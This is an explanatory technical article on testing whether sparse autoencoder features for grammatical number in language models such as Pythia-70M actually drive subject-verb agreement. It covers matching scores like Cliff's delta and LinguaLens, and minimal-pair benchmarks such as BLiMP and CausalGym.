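# Causal tests of grammatical sparse features with minimal pairs

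## Sparse features, agreement and the question of use

In a causal test of a grammatical feature, researchers find a pattern in a language model's internal activity that accompanies some grammatical category, such as a plural subject. They change that pattern while the model processes a sentence and check whether this changes the relative probabilities the model assigns to a grammatical and an ungrammatical continuation. The patterns come from sparse autoencoders, small networks that break the model's activity into many separate parts called features. The test sentences come in minimal pairs, which are two sentences or sentence beginnings that differ only in the grammatical property under test. Much of this work concerns subject-verb agreement in English.

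### Tokens, probabilities and activation vectors

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). After "The dogs in the park", a model might give "are" a probability of 0.12 and "is" a probability of 0.03 (invented numbers). Researchers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities. A log-probability is zero for a certain outcome and becomes more negative as the outcome gets less likely. The preference margin is the log-probability of the grammatical form minus that of the ungrammatical form, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Here it is ln 0.12 − ln 0.03 = ln 4, or about 1.39. A positive margin means that the model gives the grammatical form the higher probability. The margin doesn't change if the model shifts probability towards a third word, such as "were", and the probabilities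 of "are" and "is" shrink in proportion.

The model's layers sit between the text and the probabilities. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes them for Pythia-70M, an open model with about 70 million parameters and six layers. The model first looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each token. Each layer then computes a new vector for each token and adds it to that token's running total. So every token has an activation vector at every layer, and "the activation vector at *dogs* in layer 3" refers to a specific list of 512 numbers.

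Nearly all of this computation stays within one token's column of vectors. Only the attention sublayers carry information from one token to a later one. The model predicts the verb from the vector at the last token, "park", but the plural noun that determines the verb's form, "dogs", is three tokens earlier. To make the verb agree, attention must therefore carry information about "dogs" forward to "park".

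### Agreement across an intervening noun

An English verb in the present tense agrees in number with its subject, as in "the dog is" and "the dogs are". In "The dogs in the park are", the noun nearest the verb, "park", is singular but doesn't determine the verb's form. Linguists call such a noun an attractor. A model that copied the number of the last noun would get "The dogs are" right but "The dogs in the park are" wrong.

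People also make this mistake, which is called agreement attraction. In the example from *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026), a verb agrees with "cabinets" when its subject is "key". *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that more attractors generally lead to more errors in both people and language models.

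Models seem to learn something like the last-noun rule before they learn the real agreement rule. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters through training, with ten random seeds for each size, and scored each type of sentence separately. At first the models gave "is" a higher probability than "are" almost everywhere, presumably because "is" is more common. Somewhere between training steps 128 and 512, accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects that stood alone or had a plural attractor. It did not rise for plural subjects with a singular attractor, and it fell for singular subjects with a plural attractor. All the conditions improved together only later. Most of these differences were not visible in the average over all sentences.

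In "The dogs are", the subject is also the last noun, so a "plural subject" feature would behave the same as a feature for a plural last noun. The two behave differently only in sentences with a mismatched attractor, which is why so many of the experiments use such sentences.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

Grammatical number can rarely be found in a single position of the activation vector, because single positions tend to respond to unrelated things. Solinsky and Pakhomov give the example of a unit in an image classifier that responded to both lipstick and wild boars. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns directions, which are fixed combinations of all the positions, and it learns many more of them than the vector has positions.

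In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, with the error term written out, the whole device is three lines:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon$$

The encoder, in the top line, turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $f$. Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one feature, which is how strongly that feature fires on this token. The decoder, in the middle line, multiplies each feature's direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) by its activation, then adds up the results and a constant to get the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$. The reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ is the part of $x$ that $\hat{x}$ misses.

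The function $\sigma$ makes $f$ sparse, and three versions are in common use. ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and a training penalty on the sum of the activations pushes most of the others to zero. TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU sets every entry below a threshold to zero, with the threshold learned separately for each feature, and training penalizes the number of features that remain active. In all three versions, training also reduces the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$.

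In a toy example of these steps, the activation vector at the token "dogs" has only three numbers, (3.0, 2.0, 0.1), and the dictionary has five features. The encoder scores each feature by taking the dot product of its direction and the vector, with all constants set to zero. A TopK rule then keeps the two features with the highest scores.

| Feature (invented label) | Direction | Encoder score | Activation after TopK |
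|---|---|---|---|
| plural noun | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| animal | (0, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| profession | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 1.72 | 0 |
| verb | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |
| place | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −1.12 | 0 |

The vector is now a short list of features, with "plural noun" at 3.0 and "animal" at 2.0. The decoder turns the list back into (3.0, 2.0, 0), and the reconstruction error is (0, 0, 0.1). An experimenter can edit the list, for instance by setting "plural noun" to zero, then decode it again and run the rest of the model on the altered vector.

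Real dictionaries are far larger. Solinsky and Pakhomov's TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M have 32,768 features for a vector of 512 numbers, 64 times as many, and keep 32 features active on any token. The autoencoders released in *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) have roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time.

The autoencoder never rebuilds the activation vector perfectly. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports that its own Pythia-70M autoencoders fail to reconstruct 1 to 15% of the variance in the activation vectors. Some of the model's information about grammatical number could be in the missing part, where no feature would show it.

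A good reconstruction also does not show that the model uses the features. Solinsky and Pakhomov also trained autoencoders on an untrained copy of Pythia-70M, and these captured about the same fraction of the variance as the ones for the trained model, even though the untrained copy has learned no grammar. An autoencoder learns whatever regularities help it reconstruct vectors, and its training never includes grammatical labels or the model's choice of verb.

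### Firing with a category and being used

People or other language models label the features afterwards, and the labels can rest on quite different kinds of evidence. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), studying agreement in Pythia-70M, label one feature "plural subjects" and another "promotes plural verb forms" in their slides for *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The first label describes when a feature fires, and the second describes what a feature does to the output.

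A "plural subject" feature raises two questions. The first is whether it fires when the subject is plural and stays inactive when the subject is singular. An experimenter can answer this without changing the model, using a set of sentences and a score for the association. A feature that scores well is a match. The second question is whether changing the feature changes the model's choice of verb. Observation alone cannot answer this. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) states that "activation evidence alone does not establish causal contribution".

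A diagram with three parts (input, feature, output) shows the gap. An arrow means that changing the part on its left changes the part on its right.

```
INPUT                    FEATURE            OUTPUT

                   +-->  feature A  ----->  "are" over "is"
plural subject  ---|
                   +-->  feature B
```

Features A and B both fire whenever the subject is plural. They match its number equally well, so no score computed from their activations could distinguish them. The subject's number affects both features, but only A affects the verb's form. If B were set to zero, the model would still produce "are".

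B has ordinary explanations. A plural noun affects predictions other than the next verb, such as whether a later pronoun should be "it" or "they", and a feature may serve one of those predictions but not the verb. It may also serve none, since the autoencoder learns features that help reconstruct the vector, whether or not the model uses them. Solinsky and Pakhomov, who organise their experiments around the same three parts, report that in Pythia-70M more features mark plural nouns than affect the verb when altered.

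A feature can also affect the verb without tracking the subject's number, and this case is easier to overlook. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in the fifth layer that strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs when they switched it on at the last token of beginnings like "The man that the dog sees". The intervention alone made it look like part of the agreement mechanism. But the feature's ordinary activation in such sentences followed the number of the embedded noun ("dog"), not the subject ("man"), so they concluded that the model does not use it for agreement in sentences of that kind. A claim that a model uses a feature for agreement therefore needs evidence that the subject's number affects the feature and that the feature affects the verb.

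The split between detecting and acting also appears outside grammar. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models and gave each feature two scores. The input score is high when the tokens that activate a feature match the tokens its direction points to in the vocabulary. The output score is high when strengthening the feature makes the model more likely to produce those tokens. Few features scored high on both. Features in the early layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the late layers mostly showed the reverse. One feature that activated on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005.

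A low output score does not prove that the model makes no use of a feature, however. The score measures whether a feature promotes its own associated words on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". There is no reason to expect a plural feature on "dogs" to make the model say "dogs" again. If the feature has any effect, it acts through later layers to shift the model's preference between two verb forms several tokens later, so a test of use has to measure that preference.

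### What would count for and against use

Write $m$ for log P(are) − log P(is), the measure that Marks and colleagues apply to beginnings like "The teacher" and "The teachers". The effect of setting a feature $f$ to some new value $f'$ in a sentence $x$ is then

$$m(x \mid \text{do}(f = f')) - m(x)$$

where "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that the experimenter sets the value by hand and lets everything downstream recompute.

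If the model uses a plural feature for agreement, removing the feature from "dogs" in "The dogs in the park" should lower $m$, and giving "dog" in "The dog in the park" the value that the feature takes on "dogs" should raise it. The same edits to randomly chosen features should change $m$ much less. The edits should also leave the model's unrelated predictions mostly intact. If they badly degrade those predictions too, a smaller preference for "are" is only weak evidence that the model uses the feature for agreement.

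If removing the feature leaves the margin unchanged, or moves it no more than the random control does, that is evidence that the model doesn't use the feature. A shift in the wrong direction also counts against the proposed role, although it shows that the feature has some effect. A null result shows only that the model doesn't need the feature in these sentences. The feature may still contribute, because a second feature may carry the same information and compensate for the loss.

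Almost all the evidence comes from small and mid-sized models with public weights, because experimenters have to read and overwrite the network's activations. Solinsky and Pakhomov worked mainly on Pythia-70M and repeated part of the analysis on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) tests the choice between "is" and "are" on the same Gemma and Llama models and on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026), Hardy and Padó test models ranging from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to Qwen3.5 (9 billion).

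McDougall and colleagues released autoencoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and *Qwen-Scope* covers a model of 35 billion, so a shortage of autoencoders is no longer the main obstacle to testing larger models. Computing power is still a limit, and Hardy and Padó give it as their reason for not testing larger models. Solinsky and Pakhomov ran into this limit at 2 billion parameters. The shortcut that had found promising features in Pythia-70M missed important ones in the bigger models, so they tested the embedding layer's features one at a time, all 16,384 for Gemma and 32,768 for Llama.

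## When a feature counts as matching a grammatical category

Intervening on a feature takes at least one extra run of the model per sentence, and a dictionary holds tens of thousands of features. Researchers first narrow the list by scoring how well each feature matches the category. The field has no standard score, and the ones in use can give conflicting results for the same feature. The table gives invented activations for one candidate "plural noun" feature on the last word of "The teacher", "The teachers" and similar phrases.

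| Noun | Singular | Plural | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| teacher(s) | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| farmer(s) | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| girl(s) | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| dog(s) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| lamp(s) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Cliff's delta

Cliff's delta measures how little two sets of numbers overlap. Meissel and Yao (2024), in *Using Cliff's Delta as a Non-Parametric Effect Size Measure*, give the standard formula, which compares every value in one set with every value in the other. For plural activations $x_p$ and singular activations $x_s$ it is

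$$\delta = \frac{\#(x_p > x_s) - \#(x_p < x_s)}{n_p\, n_s}$$

where # counts comparisons and $n_p$ and $n_s$ are the sizes of the two sets. The table yields 25 comparisons. The plural value is higher in 20 of them, lower in 2 (the 0 on "lamps" against the 0.5 on "teacher" and on "farmer") and equal in 3, so δ = 18/25 = 0.72. A value of 1 means that every plural activation exceeds every singular one, and −1 means the reverse. Only the order matters. If the feature fired at 400 on "teachers", δ would still be 0.72.

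Solinsky and Pakhomov keep a feature for further testing if δ is above 0.7 or below −0.7, so this one would just pass. When there are no ties, a δ of 0.7 means that a randomly chosen plural activation is higher than a randomly chosen singular one 85% of the time. The cut-off makes more sense as a coarse filter than as proof of a match, because being wrong in 15% of comparisons is a lot for a feature that supposedly marks the plural. It is strict by the usual rule of thumb, which Meissel and Yao put at 0.47 for a "large" difference, but that rule comes from fields such as education, where groups of people overlap heavily. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses a related measure, the probability that a feature activates more on examples with a concept than on examples without it, which equals (δ + 1)/2 when there are no ties.

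Ties matter for sparse features because most of these features are zero most of the time. If a feature never fires on singular nouns, δ is the share of plural nouns on which it fires. Solinsky and Pakhomov largely avoid ties by defining a feature's value as the dot product of the activation vector and the feature's direction. This product is seldom exactly zero and can be negative.

### The sensitivity score

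Hardy and Padó were looking for features that fire on grammatical errors, so their category is "ungrammatical" and their sentences come in grammatical and ungrammatical pairs. Their sensitivity score for feature $j$ is its mean activation on the ungrammatical sentences minus its mean activation on the grammatical ones:

$$\Phi_j = \frac{1}{N\,T} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( z_{i,t,j}^{\text{bad}} - z_{i,t,j}^{\text{good}} \right)$$

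Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $T$ the number of tokens in a sentence, and $z$ the activation. Tokens before the word that differs contribute nothing, because the model processes text from left to right and the two sentences are identical up to that point.

The score can distinguish a feature that detects errors from one that detects a particular word only if the data contain the same words used both correctly and incorrectly. An example with two pairs of four-token sentences shows why. The
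 first pair is "The dogs are here" and "The dogs is here", and the second is "The dog is here" and "The dog are here". If an error-detecting feature fires at 3 on the wrong verb in each pair and nowhere else, its score is (3 + 3)/(2 × 4) = 0.75. If another feature fires at 3 on every "is" and nowhere else, it adds 3 in the first pair, where "is" is ungrammatical, and subtracts 3 in the second, where "is" is grammatical, so its score is 0. With the first pair alone, both features would score 3/4 = 0.75.

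The sensitivity score also has no natural scale. It averages raw activations, so a feature that fires very strongly on a few sentences can outrank one that fires weakly but reliably. Hardy and Padó set no minimum score. They take the $k$ highest-scoring features in a layer (15 for GPT-2 small), so they always get candidates, even when the best ones are poor. Many of their candidates also affected grammatical sentences when ablated.

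### Sufficiency and necessity in LinguaLens

The largest search for grammatical matches so far covers 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, wrote 50 sentences containing each phenomenon and edited each one minimally to remove it. For the linking verb "be", for example, "My grandmother was a nurse" becomes "My grandmother worked as a nurse". Both versions are supposed to be grammatical, so these are not minimal pairs in the sense used here, and they give no preference margin. (The rule did not always hold. One of the published examples is "He was able to stable the situation".)

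They reduce each activation to on or off. Let $Z^{(1)}$ be 1 if the feature is on in the sentence with the phenomenon, and $Z^{(0)}$ be 1 if it is on in the edited sentence. Then

$$\text{PS} = \Pr[Z^{(1)} = 1 \mid Z^{(0)} = 0]$$

$$\text{PN} = \Pr[Z^{(0)} = 0 \mid Z^{(1)} = 1]$$

$$\text{FRC} = \frac{2\,\text{PS}\cdot\text{PN}}{\text{PS} + \text{PN}}$$

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is how often adding the phenomenon switches the feature on, among pairs where the feature was off without the phenomenon. The probability of necessity (PN) is how often removing the phenomenon switches the feature off, among pairs where the feature was on. Feature representation confidence (FRC) is the harmonic mean of PS and PN, so it stays low if either one is low.

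The feature in the table counts as on when its activation is above zero. It is off for "girl", "dog" and "lamp" and turns on in the plural for two of the three, so PS = 0.67. It is on for "teachers", "farmers", "girls" and "dogs" and turns off in the singular for two of the four, so PN = 0.50. FRC is 0.57, which looks mediocre for a feature that just passed the Cliff's delta cut-off. The measures disagree because of "teacher" and "farmer", since a rise from 0.5 to 4.0 counts as a clear difference under Cliff's delta but as no change under PS and PN.

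So the result depends on the threshold at which a feature counts as on. Jing and colleagues set it at the feature's median activation over the whole corpus and count values equal to the median as on. Taken literally, this rule would fail for any feature that is inactive in more than half the corpus, because its median is zero and it would count as on everywhere. Presumably their code handles such features differently from the printed formula.

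They applied the scores to Llama-3.1-8B. They first kept the quarter of features whose activation changed most, on average, between the two versions of a sentence. They then ranked these by FRC and finally gave the activation patterns of the top ten to GPT-4o, which judged whether each feature encoded the phenomenon. Three linguists checked 290 of these judgments and agreed with 279. The table shows the average scores of the features that remained.

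| Domain | Language | PS | PN | FRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | English | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Morphology | Chinese | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Syntax | English | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Syntax | Chinese | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Semantics | English | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Semantics | Chinese | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Pragmatics | English | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Pragmatics | Chinese | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

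These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the features were selected using the same sentences on which they were scored. Pure luck is not the main problem, however. If 32,768 features each rose or fell at random between the two sentences of a pair, about 32 would rise in all of ten pairs, but practically none would rise in all of fifty. Jing and colleagues also tested three of their features on related constructions. The past-tense feature fired in 80 of 80 past-tense sentences and in none of 80 sentences for each of the endings "-er", "-ing", "-less" and "-ness". This is good evidence that the feature responds to something specific to past-tense sentences.

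The names PS and PN come from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. The causal language is justified for the step from sentence to feature, because Jing and colleagues change the sentence and observe the feature change. But a high score is not evidence that the model uses the feature. "Necessity" here means that the phenomenon is necessary for the feature to activate, not that the feature is necessary for the model. Replacing every layer after the autoencoder with random numbers would wreck the model's grammar but leave PS, PN, FRC, Cliff's delta and the sensitivity score unchanged, because none of them depends on the model's predictions. Jing and colleagues test the step from feature to output separately, by intervening on a handful of their features.

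### Parts of speech in Llama-3-8B

All of these scores rate one feature at a time, but a category may be spread over many features, none of which matches it well alone. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility for the 17 part-of-speech tags in the GUM treebank, an annotated English corpus of 14,353 sentences.

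They ran the corpus through Llama-3-8B and recorded the activations of a 131,072-feature autoencoder at layer 30, close to the output. For each tag, they trained a linear classifier to separate its tokens from all others, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero, and ranked the features by weight. They then added features in ranked order until 95% of the tag's tokens activated at least one of them. This took 16 features for adpositions (mostly prepositions), 34 for nouns and 60 for proper nouns. The groups for all 17 tags together contained 498 features, 12% of which belonged to more than one group.

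These 498 features were enough to predict the tags of held-out tokens with 89% accuracy. When Bondielli and colleagues replaced them with randomly chosen features, accuracy fell to 23%. The groups therefore contain the information, but they are much worse at excluding other categories. The researchers measured this with a distinctiveness score, which divides the rate at which a tag's own group fires on its tokens by the sum of the rates at which all 17 groups fire on them. The average was 0.27, where 1 would be perfect and 0.06 is chance. The score was 0.34 for nouns, which means that nearly three groups fire on a typical noun, and 0.09 for interjections, or about ten groups. In short test sentences such as "I see the dog", the groups detected 94% of the tags that were present, but only 19% of their firings were correct.

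Some of this accuracy may reflect vocabulary rather than grammar. When the researchers gave each word a random tag, a classifier could still learn to reproduce those tags with 54% accuracy, compared with 88% for the real ones. They conclude that word identity plays a minor role. That is harder to accept given another of their baselines, a classifier trained on the model's embedding layer, which also reached 88% even though a word has the same vector there in every sentence. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a list of words with their usual tags is enough to tag many words correctly.

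Bondielli and colleagues write that their classifier weights are not direct causal evidence, and that causal interventions would be needed to establish whether the model uses these features for grammar.

### What else a high score can reflect

A high score can be misleading even as a description of when a feature fires, because the feature may be firing on something else that occurs with the category in the test sentences.

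Meaning is one such thing. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that the plural features in Pythia-70M's embedding layer responded to different kinds of noun. One fired mostly on people ("men", "children", "farmers"), another on objects ("lamps", "trucks", "screws"), and a third on a mixture of art and religion ("songs", "poets", "saints"). The invented feature above behaves like the first. Replacing "teacher" and "farmer" in the table with "truck" and "table", on which it never fires, lowers δ from 0.72 to 10/25 = 0.40, so whether it passes the 0.7 cut-off depends on the choice of nouns. A list made up only of people would make it look like a general plural feature, and someone who then tested it on "The lamps in the park" would find no effect and might wrongly conclude that the model never uses it.

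A feature can also respond to particular words, most likely when the category has few members. In the short test sentences of Bondielli and colleagues, the activations for determiners took a single value wherever the determiner was always "the", and varied only where the sentences alternated between "a" or "an" and no determiner. A few features for individual words can cover such a category without any feature for "determiner". The researchers therefore interpret the small groups for determiners and conjunctions mainly as a sign of small vocabularies. The "grandmother" pair from *LinguaLens* has the same weakness, since a feature for the word "was" would switch on and off with the linking verb. Including sentences with "is" and "are" helps, but adding sentences where "was" is not a linking verb ("She was sleeping") would help more.

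The third coincidence is position. Many of the test sentences began with "I", and some of the features that fired there looked like pronoun features. When Bondielli and colleagues put "1." in front, as in "1. I saw the cute cat", all the features that had fired on "I" in the example they report fired on the numeral instead, so they had been responding to the first token of the text. Pairs like "The dog" and "The dogs" rule this out because the noun is in the same position in both. They don't rule out the other two coincidences, which depend on the choice of words across pairs.

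### The same gap in probing research

Before sparse autoencoders existed, researchers had already faced the problem that activations can match a grammatical category without the model using that information. In the late 2010s, researchers often studied language models by training probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as part of speech from a model's activation vectors. Probes were often very accurate, but their accuracy didn't show that the model relied on the information they used.

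In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested that conclusion on BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the direction it used from the activation vectors. They then trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process until no probe could beat guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

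In BERT's final layer, with the input words visible, probes could identify the coarse part of speech with 92% accuracy. Removing that information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing random directions cut it only to 90%. Probes could also identify where phrases began and ended, with 85% and 83% accuracy against about 59% for guessing, but removing that information raised word-prediction accuracy by a fraction of a point. Across the six properties they tested, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe could identify a property and how much removing it reduced word-prediction accuracy, though six is a small number for a correlation.

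BERT may still use phrase boundaries despite the phrase-boundary result. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing phrase-boundary information from the final layer lowered performance by about one point, and removing it from some middle layers had a larger effect. They also warn that their method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and that it may remove correlated information too. A probe result is therefore weak evidence of whether a model uses a property, and a removal result applies only to the layer and kind of input tested.

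Sparse features avoid one weakness of probes because the autoencoder is trained without the category labels and so cannot learn a category just to predict them. Picking the best match out of tens of thousands of features brings some of that weakness back. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) changed the information in the activation vectors to a different value, rather than only removing it, and measured the effect on agreement.

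## Measuring a grammaticality preference with minimal pairs

A causal test compares a model's preference before and after an intervention, so researchers have to measure that preference as a number. The term "minimal pair" covers two ways of doing this. In the first, researchers compare the probabilities of a whole grammatical sentence and a whole ungrammatical one. In the second, they take two sentence beginnings, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, and compare the probabilities of two verb forms as the next token. The two methods can give different results for the same sentence, and some features can affect only one of them.

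### Whole sentences: BLiMP

The best-known collection of whole-sentence pairs is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, or BLiMP. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built it by writing grammar templates and filling them automatically from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 words. They produced 67 sets of 1,000 pairs and grouped them under 12 phenomena. Hardy and Padó and *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) count 13 phenomena in the same data. Hardy and Padó's extra one covers the restrictions that verbs place on the meaning of their nouns. Six of the 67 sets test subject-verb agreement, with pairs like "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla".

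The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The preference margin for a pair is therefore

$$M = \sum_{t} \log P(x_t^{\text{good}} \mid x_{<t}^{\text{good}}) - \sum_{t} \log P(x_t^{\text{bad}} \mid x_{<t}^{\text{bad}})$$

A model gets a pair right if $M$ is positive, and its BLiMP score is the percentage of pairs it gets right. Guessing would give 50%. The version of GPT-2 that Warstadt and colleagues tested scored 81.5%, individual human raters 88.6%, and a model based on counts of five-word sequences 61.2%. The score uses only the sign of $M$, but causal tests also need its size, because an intervention can weaken a preference without reversing it.

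Automatically generated sentences can be implausible and too similar in structure, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP for both problems. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that BLiMP contains sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argue that both members of such a pair are equally implausible, so the difference between them still reflects grammar. That seems right, but the lack of variety is a bigger problem for tests of features, because a feature that responds to a regularity in the templates could look like a grammatical one.

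The two sentences in a pair may also split into different numbers of tokens, which skews their probabilities. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) therefore uses only the BLiMP pairs whose sentences have the same number of tokens.

The table works through one pair, "The dogs are numerous" and "The dogs is numerous", with invented probabilities.

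| Token | Probability in the grammatical sentence | Probability in the ungrammatical sentence | Difference in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dogs | same | same | 0 |
| are / is | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.22 |
| numerous | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 1.61 |
| Whole sentence | | | 1.39 |

This model gives the wrong verb the higher probability, but it still gets the pair right because "numerous" is five times as likely after "are" as after "is". Warstadt and colleagues raise this possibility with a similar example. They compared whole-sentence scoring with scoring at the critical word alone and found broadly similar accuracy on average. One exception was the Transformer-XL model, which did much worse on agreement under whole-sentence scoring. This suggests that the words after the verb often reversed a correct preference.

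### Next tokens: SyntaxGym and CausalGym

The second method goes back to a set of 34 English test suites known as SyntaxGym, which Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, assembled on the pattern of psychology experiments. They measure probability at a critical point instead of over the whole sentence, and most suites require several comparisons to come out right together. One agreement item has four versions:

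- The author near the senators is good.
- The author near the senators are good. (ungrammatical)
- The authors near the senator is good. (ungrammatical)
- The authors near the senator are good.

A model passes the item only if it gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after the first subject and a lower one after the second. A model that always preferred "is" would get half of the individual comparisons right but pass no items.

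These suites have fewer than 50 items each and include ungrammatical sentences. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) turns them into templates and recombines the parts to generate many more examples. Both members of each pair are grammatical, so that researchers can study how a change in the subject changes the verb. A pair consists of two sentence beginnings and the verb form that should follow each, such as "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". The attractor, "the senators", stays the same. The benchmark has 29 such tasks, 28 of them adapted from SyntaxGym.

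Call one beginning $b$, the verb form that agrees with its subject $y_b$, and the form that agrees with the subject of the other beginning $y_s$. The preference margin is

$$m(b) = \log P(y_b \mid b) - \log P(y_s \mid b)$$

With a plural subject, the margin is log P(are) − log P(is). Arora and colleagues measure an intervention's effect by its log odds-ratio, which is the margin before the intervention minus the margin after it.

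Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.20 and "are" 0.05 after "The author near the senators". The margin is ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39. An experimenter then overwrites part of the model's activity with the corresponding activity from "The authors near the senators", and the probabilities become 0.06 and 0.12. The margin is now ln(0.06/0.12) = −0.69, so the log odds-ratio is 1.39 − (−0.69) = 2.08. A log odds-ratio of zero would mean no effect. The log odds-ratio alone isn't enough to tell whether the preference reversed, since a model that started with a margin of 4 would still favour "is" after a drop of 2.08.

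This measure depends on the two verb forms being real alternatives, which is not true of every grammatical contrast. Negative polarity items, such as "any" and "ever", normally need a negation, a question or something similar before them. When "any" is out of place, "some" is only one of many words that could replace it. Kumon and Yanaka therefore compare the probability of the same word after the two sentence beginnings. For contrasts in which each beginning has its own correct form, they show that their measure and CausalGym's give the same average.

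### Features that fire too late to affect the verb

A left-to-right model assigns a word its probability before it reads the word. For a whole-sentence pair that differs only in the verb, write $c$ for the shared beginning, $v$ for the verb and $r$ for everything after it. The margin splits into two parts:

$$M = \log\frac{P(v_{\text{good}} \mid c)}{P(v_{\text{bad}} \mid c)} + \log\frac{P(r \mid c, v_{\text{good}})}{P(r \mid c, v_{\text{bad}})}$$

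The first part is the next-token margin. The model computes it entirely from the activation vectors of the shared beginning, which are identical in the two sentences. A feature that fires only on a wrong verb is inactive there, so ablating it does not change the first part. The ablation can change only the second part, the probability of the words after the verb.

In the example above, suppose a feature fires on the wrong "is" and ablating it raises the probability of "numerous" after "The dogs is" from 0.0004 to 0.001. The whole-sentence margin then falls from 1.39 to 0.47, but the verb's share of it is still −0.22.

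Hardy and Padó looked for error-detecting features, which they hypothesized lower the sentence's probability. But when a detector fires on a wrong verb, the verb's low probability is already fixed, so the detector can only make later words less likely. In some BLiMP pairs, almost nothing follows the error. In "Rachelle had bought that chairs", the error comes in the last word, and only the full stop follows. If a candidate feature fires earlier in the sentence, ablating it could change the verb's probability, but the feature would then be acting before there was any error to detect.

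A subject-number feature that is active on "dogs" fires early enough that ablating it can change the verb's probability, and either method can detect this change. But swapping the feature's value between the members of a whole-sentence pair with a shared beginning has no effect, because both contain "dogs" and the feature has the same value in both. In a CausalGym pair, the other beginning contains "dog", which provides a different value to swap in.

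BLiMP covers much more of grammar. Many of its pairs have no single word at which the two sentences can be compared, for instance "Which bikes is John fixing?" and "Which is John fixing bikes?". BLiMP can also be used to check results from next-token tests. Kumon and Yanaka used next-token probabilities to find three attention heads in Pythia-1B that help the model link a word like "who" to the gap it leaves later in the sentence. They multiplied the output of these heads by factors of up to 1.5 and rescored the model on BLiMP. Accuracy on most of the relevant sets rose or stayed level, which makes it less likely that the heads affect only the words in the first test.

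### Why one verb pair is not enough

Most of the examples so far use "is" and "are", which are convenient because they're common. But these verbs also form the progressive ("is running"), as "has" and "have" form the perfect ("has run"), so an intervention that affects the choice of tense or aspect could change the ratio of "is" to "are". With a single verb pair, an experimenter can't tell whether a feature promotes singular verbs in general or just the word "is".

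Common verbs also inflate the model's score. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, point out that an agreement test could measure either whether the model can inflect any verb correctly or whether it is likely to produce a correctly inflected one. They found that the usual tests overestimate the first ability, and that models score up to 40% better on verbs to which they assign high probability in the context.

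One remedy is to add up the probabilities of many verbs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) does this for about 1,100 pairs of singular and plural forms. But a handful of common verbs can dominate the sum, because verb probabilities fall off steeply. Solinsky and Pakhomov expected "is/are", "has/have" and "does/do" to outweigh almost all the others in Pythia-70M, so they designed a different metric, $B$.

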